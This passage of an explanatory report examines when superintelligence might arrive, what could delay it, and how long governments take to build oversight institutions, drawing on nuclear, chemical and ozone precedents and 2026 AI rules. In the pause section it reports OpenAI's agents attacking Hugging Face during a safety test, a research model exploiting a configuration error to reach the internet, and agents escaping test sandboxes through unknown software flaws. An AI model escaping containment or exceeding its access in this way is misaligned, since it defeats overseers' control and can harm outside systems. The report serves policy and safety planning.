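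Some companies may run short of money before they run short of chips. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), reported that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Its second-quarter costs were about $19 billion, nearly three times its revenue. Growth of 18% a quarter would roughly double revenue in a year, far short of the five- to sevenfold growth that the AI Futures Project expects.

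Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster. It passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and by the end of July it was running at more than $65 billion a year. The company's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is more than four times what OpenAI spent in the second quarter. So a lack of money probably won't stop the leading company in 2027, though it could stop a rival.

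The table shows roughly how much time slower growth would add. It assumes that chips and software each account for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development.

| Time left at the recent pace | If chips grow half as fast | If chips stop growing | If chips stop growing and software improves half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.7 years | 4 years | 8 years |
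| 4 years | 5.3 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 20 years | 40 years |

"Half as fast" means growth of about 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The last column is included because a chip shortage would probably slow software progress too, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

Limits on inputs would most plausibly add between a few months and two years to the AI Futures Project's dates. The delay is this short because Kokotajlo's calculation for the automated coder relies on inputs growing only until May 2028, and the group's model already allows for scarce chips and late data centres. The same limits could add a decade to the forecast of someone who thinks most of the work is still to be done.

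### Is an idea missing?

More chips won't help if language models lack something that they can't get from more training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they do. He argues that learning to predict words doesn't give them a working model of the physical world, which they would need in order to plan, and that human-level intelligence will require a different kind of system.

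Other critics point to continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee gets better every week, but a language model's training mostly ends before customers use it, and it usually carries little from one conversation to the next. Companies partly make up for this by letting the model keep notes, but notes help less than learning from experience would. Dwarkesh Patel's 2032 date depends on someone solving this problem.

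People also learn from far less data than AI does. AI got good at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, so a model can try a problem many times and learn from each success. Ord says that to learn to run a café profitably in the same way, AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He thinks there is little theory about how AI would become superhuman at skills like this. The 80,000 Hours review of 2026 also lists running a business among the things AI still struggles to do.

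Ord doubts that AI could easily get around these weaknesses by automating AI research and looking for the missing ideas itself. He says many forecasters picture AI research as "hill climbing", in which researchers make small changes to an existing design and keep the ones that help. Current models may be able to do that. But the field has also depended on rare ideas such as connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence out of networks of simple units, and AI hasn't shown that it can come up with such ideas.

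AI has already passed many of the barriers that sceptics named. In 2022 LeCun thought that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because this is too obvious for most people to write down. Chatbots were getting it right within about a year. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 made a similar mistake.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released") reports that in 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. Accounts differ on how much of the work Claude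 did. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, calls the solution "AI-written".

The proof doesn't fully meet Ord's objection. He said in July that AI could prove statements but hadn't shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Bernhard Riemann posed his question in 1859, so no AI had to come up with it. Ord also points out that mathematicians once spent about half their time on calculation. Calculators took that over, software later took over most algebra, and each time mathematicians still had plenty to do. In the same way, he thinks people are wrong to treat the current AI benchmark as the last, because there could be one more layer of ability after it, or ten.

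The list of fallen barriers is also a biased sample, because people remember the predictions that failed and forget the problems still unsolved. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who says language models will never do some particular thing, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing from them.

If superintelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet, the delay could be anything from a few years to several decades. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Another idea as important might take about as long to produce results, or less with AI's help, but nobody can predict when someone will have it. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that the field needs new concepts.

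### Does slow adoption delay superintelligence, or only its effects?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields like medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI the sort of power described in stories about superintelligence.

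In late 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. Much of the disagreement between them is therefore about when strong AGI will come.

Measured by revenue, AI adoption has hardly begun. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is about a sixth of one percent of Kokotajlo's figure of $40 trillion for a fully automated economy. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since customers may get much more from AI than they pay for, but it would have to understate adoption by a factor of hundreds to change that conclusion.

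However, an AI company can use its own AI for research on the day it finishes training a model, without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. Exame reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories. The best AI could then continue to work on the next model even though nobody outside was using it.

Slow adoption could delay the first superintelligence indirectly. A company with fewer customers has less money for chips, and it learns less about how its AI fails in ordinary use. These effects would probably delay it by months, or by a year or two if investors lost patience.

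Slow adoption could, however, delay mature superintelligence by years, and by decades in the most cautious professions, because by definition it acts widely in the physical economy. Ord says people often confuse intelligence with capability. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant university graduate who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job in the world, but would be a risky choice to run Apple without knowing the company's culture or having the trust of its staff. Many copies could pool their experience and learn faster than one person, but they couldn't learn from a recession that hasn't happened yet. Ord puts this extra delay at between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

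### The pauses of 2026

Another mistake on Ord's list is treating a forecast of when AI *could* arrive as a forecast of when it *will*. Companies can choose to go more slowly than they could, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones, 刘 reports.

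The monitoring uses extra computing power for as long as it runs, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computing power used to run the AI it monitors. A company whose computing power grows 3.3-fold a year would make up for that in about two months.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments. Some used previously unknown flaws in open-source software to move between systems and reach the live internet.

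OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November.

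Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's abilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). UA.News notes that smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

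Outsiders can't check any of this very well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company kept releasing products all autumn. But the blogger believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

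A pause by one company can delay the frontier only until a competitor catches up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stopped for good, the most advanced AI would arrive a few months later. If every US company stopped, the delay would be closer to a year, and perhaps longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models.

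The pauses of 2026 probably delayed superintelligence by weeks, or at most a few months. Anthropic tries to set an example by staying near the front, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages other companies to race too, which might have shortened the delay. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had "a real competitive cost", which suggests that much longer pauses are unlikely while rivals are free to continue.

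### Laws and war

A law could slow every AI company in a country at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation to slow development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"), regulators could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

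Such a wait would have little effect at the current pace, since researchers could keep using the previous model. It would matter much more during a takeoff. If AI passed through six generations on its way from automated research to superintelligence, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months in total, which is longer than the whole takeoff in some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks.

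OpenAI has proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI also wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of AI ability. Such limits could delay superintelligence for decades if governments enforced them everywhere. Limits in only one country would have the same problem as a pause by one company. Both companies' plans are still proposals, and neither sets a numerical limit on ability.

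A war over Taiwan could delay superintelligence by cutting the supply of new AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and replacing its factories would take years. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so AI research could continue. If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing for three years, and progress fell to between a quarter and a half of its recent speed, the world would lose roughly one and a half to two and a quarter years of progress. A longer war, or one that destroyed data centres and power stations, could delay progress much more. Governments might respond by putting more money into AI, which would recover some of the lost time.

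The danger of war may depend on how close superintelligence is. Ord argues that China would have a strong incentive to attack first if the United States seemed about to build a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. A forecaster who expects rapid AI progress should therefore give a higher probability to a delay caused by war than one who expects slow progress.

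## How long do governing institutions take to build, and which would be working by 2030?

If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, governments have about four years to prepare, counting from December 2026. Some of the kinds of institutions proposed for AI, such as an international inspectorate, have taken much longer than that to build in other fields. The relevant lead time runs from the decision to create an institution until it can do its job, rather than until it officially opens, because some institutions open years before they can do anything useful.

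### From a speech to an inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and people often suggest it as a model for governing AI. Its early history includes all the usual stages of building an institution: recognising the problem, negotiating, ratifying (or legislating, for a national body), hiring staff, building technical capacity, and enforcing the rules.

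Governments recognised the problem early. David Fischer (2007), a senior IAEA official for most of the agency's first quarter-century, traces these checks, known as nuclear "safeguards", to a November 1945 declaration by the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada. A first detailed plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed because of the Cold War. On 8 December 1953, after the Soviet Union had also acquired the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious agency to the UN General Assembly.

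Negotiating the IAEA's statute took almost three years. A group of twelve countries, including both superpowers, presented the draft, according to the IAEA's account of its own history. The IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016) reports that all 81 countries at the conference approved it on 23 October 1956. Ratification took only nine more months, and the agency came into existence on 29 July 1957, once 26 countries had ratified, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

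The IAEA still couldn't inspect anything. Fischer, in *Looking back*, recalled that for several years the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Countries that traded nuclear material relied on American checks or those of the European agency Euratom, or did without. Euratom finished its system before the IAEA did. In 1958 the IAEA's board met six or seven times, for a week at a time, and argued about matters such as which delegation should represent China. IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge only in 1963, and the agency launched two comprehensive systems between 1964 and 1971.

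The IAEA took less than four years to create and more than eight years in total to carry out its first inspection. A plan for an AI agency based on the IAEA's 1957 opening would allow less than half the time the IAEA needed to begin inspections.

Other institutions are delayed at other stages. Diplomats spent twelve years, from 1980 to 1992, negotiating the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took effect only in 1997. But while countries were ratifying it, a preparatory commission wrote procedures and trained inspectors, so the first inspections came within weeks of that date. The IAEA's preparatory commission, by contrast, worked mainly on arranging the agency's first conference. An AI agency could save years by hiring and training its inspectors while parliaments debate the treaty.

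### How long the others took

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, took longer to set up than the IAEA. The UN General Assembly first formally discussed the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* dates the treaty's adoption to June 1968 and its entry into force to 5 March 1970.

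Each lead time in the table runs from a formal proposal, the opening of talks or, for the nuclear accident convention, the accident itself, so it mostly leaves out the time governments took to recognise the problem.

| Institution | Start | Legal or official start | First real use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | June 1997: inspections | 17 years |
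| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1959 | March 1970 | 1971: IAEA completes the matching safeguards system | 11–12 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 1962: first inspection | More than 8 years |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026: powers to fine makers of general-purpose models | 5 years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | July 1989: first limits on ozone-destroying chemicals | 2.5 years |
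| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027: incident reports | Just under 2 years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026: preliminary report | Just under 2 years |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | Mid-2024: tests of unreleased models | A little over a year |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | April 1986 | October 1986 | October 1986: duty to notify | 6 months |

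The starting point can change these figures a lot. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol took fifteen years, counting from that warning.

The EU AI Act is slow partly because it covers so much, from chatbots to medical devices and exam marking. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 came nineteen months before ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it, so lawmakers also had to add those during the negotiations. Some of the Act's duties won't apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the draft.

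### Why some were fast

Most of the fast cases built on something that already existed. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by the end of September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, which Fischer counts as part of the international response. The convention on notifying other countries took effect in October. Governments could move quickly because the IAEA already had members, lawyers and a place to meet, which it had taken the 1950s and 1960s to acquire.

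The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute inside an existing department, using existing money and without needing a new law. It announced a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into an institute that November. New York has similarly put its new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators could build on the Vienna Convention, a 1985 agreement to cooperate on the ozone layer that set no limits on chemicals but provided a framework for adding them later.

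Having few parties to persuade also helps. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had reason to think it could sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, so long as those countries accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated, but AI companies have no substitute to sell for more capable AI.

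Alarming events can make governments act faster. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The White House accord on AI came less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Several of these institutions were set up quickly because they require very little. The accident convention obliges a government to tell its neighbours about a disaster they would probably notice anyway. The UK institute tests models that companies choose to share, and has no legal power to demand access. Among the international cases that took less than three years, only the Montreal Protocol forced anyone to make less of a profitable product, so it is the most encouraging precedent for limits on AI.

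### The attempts that failed

A table of existing institutions leaves out attempts that failed or stalled, so it can't show how likely a new attempt is to succeed. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectorate. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force thirty years later, although most of its monitoring stations work.

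Even the IAEA failed to achieve what Eisenhower most wanted, which was for the superpowers to hand over so much of their nuclear material that neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack. Fischer reports in *History of the IAEA* that the United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50 kg. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700. Fischer calls the idea a "technical fix" that could not work until the two governments had decided to shrink their arsenals. An AI agency would have the same problem if it opened before the United States and China had agreed on what it should limit.

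Some AI legislation has also failed or been weakened. Utah's HB 286 would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

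Failures like these make a big difference to planning. Suppose half of all attempts fail and the successful ones take a median of four years. An attempt that starts now then has a 25% chance of producing a working institution within four years. Counting only the successes would give 50%.

### Counting back from the end of 2030

An institution that takes three years to build must be started by the end of 2027 to be working at the end of 2030. One that has to supervise the takeoff must be working before the takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts a year, the deadline becomes the end of 2029, and work on any such institution must start a year earlier.

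| Lead time | Latest start, to be working by the end of 2030 | Latest start, to be working a year earlier | Past cases nearest to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | UK AI Security Institute |
| 3 years | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | Montreal Protocol |
| 5 years | End of 2025 (past) | End of 2024 (past) | EU powers over general-purpose models |
| 10 years | End of 2020 (past) | End of 2019 (past) | IAEA inspections, NPT |

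Governments that begin in January 2027 have four years. At past speeds, that is too short for a new worldwide treaty with its own inspectors. It is also too short for a statute as broad as the EU AI Act, because experts have to write technical standards for many industries before companies can comply.

A treaty that limited one product and needed only a few countries could still be ready by 2030 if talks opened by the middle of 2028 and it moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol did. Work on a state or national law that applied to a handful of AI companies could start as late as the beginning of 2029 if it matched New York's pace. Work on a testing institute without legal powers could start later that year. None of these dates leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails.

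The IAEA lost years to quarrels that had nothing to do with reactors, so two governments determined to create an AI agency could probably build one faster. They might also start with an interim agreement, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964. But data centre inspectors would need ways to verify what the chips are doing, and engineers are still developing them.

### Today's AI rules on the same calendar

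Several governments have already done part of this work, and most of the AI rules they have agreed on will apply well before 2030.

| Rule or body | When it applies | What it could do about a superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Make the company publish its safety rules and report incidents within 15 days |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Since August 2026 | Demand information, test the model, fine its maker, remove it from the EU market |
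| White House accord | Signed September 2026; minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary controls and audits, during training as well as use |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Send in outside auditors to check compliance |
| EU high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 | Set conditions for using it in fields such as hiring and medicine |
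| US–China dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | Let each government warn the other about a serious incident |
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report July 2026 | Tell governments what the evidence shows |

**The European Union** has the strongest powers on this list. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or almost $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from sale. But these powers apply to models that companies place on the EU market. If a company in California used an unreleased model to build the next one, the Commission might have little power over it until it put a model on sale. This gap is serious if companies keep their best models in-house, as some of their staff have discussed.

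A deadline set in a statute can be postponed, as happened with the duties for high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, delayed them by sixteen months for one group of uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for the other, to 2 August 2028. Under these duties, a company that wanted to use a mature superintelligence to screen job applicants or run medical equipment in Europe would have to manage the risks and provide for human oversight, but the duties don't apply to training one.

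**The American states.** New York's RAISE Act applies closer to where a takeoff would happen. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) ("New York will require OpenAI and Anthropic to report within 72 hours").

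From January 2027, a large developer must send the state a quarterly summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. An official could therefore learn, before any release, that a company had handed its research over to AI. But a one-year takeoff would produce at most five summaries, and a four-month takeoff might produce only one. Critical incidents must be reported faster, within 72 hours of when the company concludes that one has happened or has good reason to believe so, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

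New York is also building some capacity to understand what it receives. Its new AI office, DIGIT, will work with a Binghamton University research centre that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and has $55 million in donations and capital. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But the fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its July rate, Anthropic would take in $3 million of revenue in about 24 minutes. These duties also give New York no power to stop a training run.

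California and Illinois have similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. They may be more useful than a quarterly summary if a company is hiding something. Illinois adds independent audits, which start in 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of that year, which would give auditors time for perhaps one round before the takeoff.

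Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the term for any AI, including today's. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of the company's board.

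At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatory companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

If they keep to these dates, the accord will have gone from signature to working controls in four months, faster than anything in the historical table. It also covers training, so it could catch a dangerous model before release. But it has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't seem to bind the rest of the industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. An auditor who found that a company had lost control of its AI could tell the board, and the board could ignore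 the warning. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies for possibly deceptive practices, and falsely claiming to follow the accord could count as one, so the commission might have some leverage.

**Congress.** No US federal law would compel a company to do any of this. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, which could have blocked further laws like New York's. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

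Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Of the measures here, this one targets an intelligence explosion most directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

The chances of a strong federal AI law depend on the president. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation on AI, so a strong law needs his signature, enough Republican votes to override his veto, or a new president. The next president takes office in January 2029, which leaves 23 months until the end of 2030. That is about as long as New York needed,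 but an institution that took that long to build would be too late to supervise a takeoff that began in 2029.

Congress could also delay the states through a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, objects to the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A freeze that began in 2027 would last until 2030.

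The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before his November trip to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

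Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. An incident channel resembles the accident convention of 1986 and could be working within months if both sides want it. The channel would be useful if an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and began to attack computers in the other. The dialogue might also lead to something stronger, since the IAEA's safeguards made little progress until the two superpowers began to agree on them.

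The UN's scientific panel can only inform. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* reports that UN members proposed it in September 2024 and established it in August 2025. The UN then took until February 2026 to select the members, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The politics and appointments took about seventeen months, compared with about four for the scientists to produce that report.

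Now that the panel exists, it can react faster. By September it had published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. But in July it had warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A panel that reviews evidence can't do much about that problem by itself.

In September, 22 countries signed a declaration that AI must remain under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses a capability threshold, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. If a president or prime minister formally proposed such an institution in January 2027 and it developed at the IAEA's pace, its statute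 would take effect in August 2030 and its inspectors would make their first visit around 2035.

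## How should anyone plan when the date is this uncertain?

Published forecasts run from the late 2020s to the second half of the century, and past institutions took between six months and seventeen years to build. A government that plans only for 2030 would reject a worldwide treaty as too slow to be worth starting, while one that plans only for 2050 could have nothing ready if the takeoff begins in 2029.

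### Broad timelines

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should stop trying to work out whose date is right. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone who adopts one expert's narrow range must be nearly sure that all the others are wrong. He therefore thinks a sensible forecast should span decades.

Many experts' own forecasts already span a wide range of dates. Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, as of early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. If he had just said "four years", Ord points out, nearly everyone would have taken him to mean three to five. A policymaker who talked through the forecast with Kokotajlo might conclude that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential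 terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range.

The same forecast gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.) A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a one in three chance of preparing for the right one.

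Ord warns ministers against using the uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't until the event is very close, when only crude responses will be left.

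He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. The people who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

If AI arrives late, the world will be different by then. In 2028 we would probably still have the same US president, leading companies and main technologies as now. By 2035 a financial crash might have removed today's leading companies, and China might have built its own advanced chip industry in response to US export controls. High unemployment might also have changed what voters want from AI regulation. So Ord advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on plans that fit today's companies and politicians, and to be more open to ideas that wouldn't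 work yet. He also suggests spending less time following the daily AI news.

Slow projects are worth doing too, because the date could be late. A book takes about five years to have much effect, but on Ord's forecast the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of its expected value. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he had thought there was no time to write another. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI into account.

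### A worked example

In this invented forecast, superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2035 and 65% by the end of 2040. The table shows the chance that a project is finished before superintelligence arrives.

| Length of project | Begun in January 2028 | Begun in January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 80% (finished at the end of 2030) | 55% (finished at the end of 2035) |
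| Eight years | 55% (finished at the end of 2035) | 35% (finished at the end of 2040) |

On this forecast, the eight-year project has a 55% chance of being ready in time, compared with 80% for the three-year project. Other things being equal, the eight-year project is the better choice if it would do more than about 1.45 times as much good (80/55). It also loses more from delay. Starting five years late would remove 36% of its chance of being ready, compared with 31% for the three-year project.

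The numbers for 2033 are calculated from what a planner knows today. They would change if 2033 came and nobody had built a superintelligence. If the forecast's 25% for 2031–2035 is spread evenly over those years, the chance of arrival by then was 30%. Dividing by the remaining 70% raises the three-year project's chance of finishing in time from 55% to 79%, and the eight-year project's from 35% to 50%. The three-year project would look almost as safe as it did in 2028, so an official who had put it off once could easily put it off again for the same reason, until it was too late.

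The example assumes that every project succeeds, so the real chances would be lower. It also assumes that an institution is useful even if it opens only the day before superintelligence arrives. An institution that must be working a year earlier, to supervise the takeoff, has a 75% chance of being ready in time with a three-year project and 51% with an eight-year one. These chances are only a little lower than in the example because the forecast covers decades.

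Cost matters more, and the table leaves it out. A cheap project with a 20% chance of being ready could be worth funding even when an expensive one with an 80% chance is not. The table also counts a project as worthless until it is complete, but an eight-year plan to build an inspectorate might produce some useful inspectors after two years.

Waiting can also improve the result. Starting in January 2030 instead of 2028 would lower the three-year project's chance to 70% and the eight-year project's to 47%. To justify the delay, what people learned in those two years would have to make the first institution about 14% better and the second about 17% better. That could easily happen. With two more years, for example, the EU AI Act's drafters would have learned about ChatGPT. A five-year wait is harder to justify, because the three-year project would have to end up 45% better and the eight-year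 project 57% better. And some lessons, such as how to inspect a data centre, come only from starting.

### Does an early date deserve extra weight?

People who work on AI risk often say that their work has more "leverage" if AI arrives early, meaning that it would make more difference. Fewer people are prepared for an early date, so each extra person counts for more. The danger is probably greater too. The people who run AI companies today, whom some safety researchers know personally, would also still be making the decisions.

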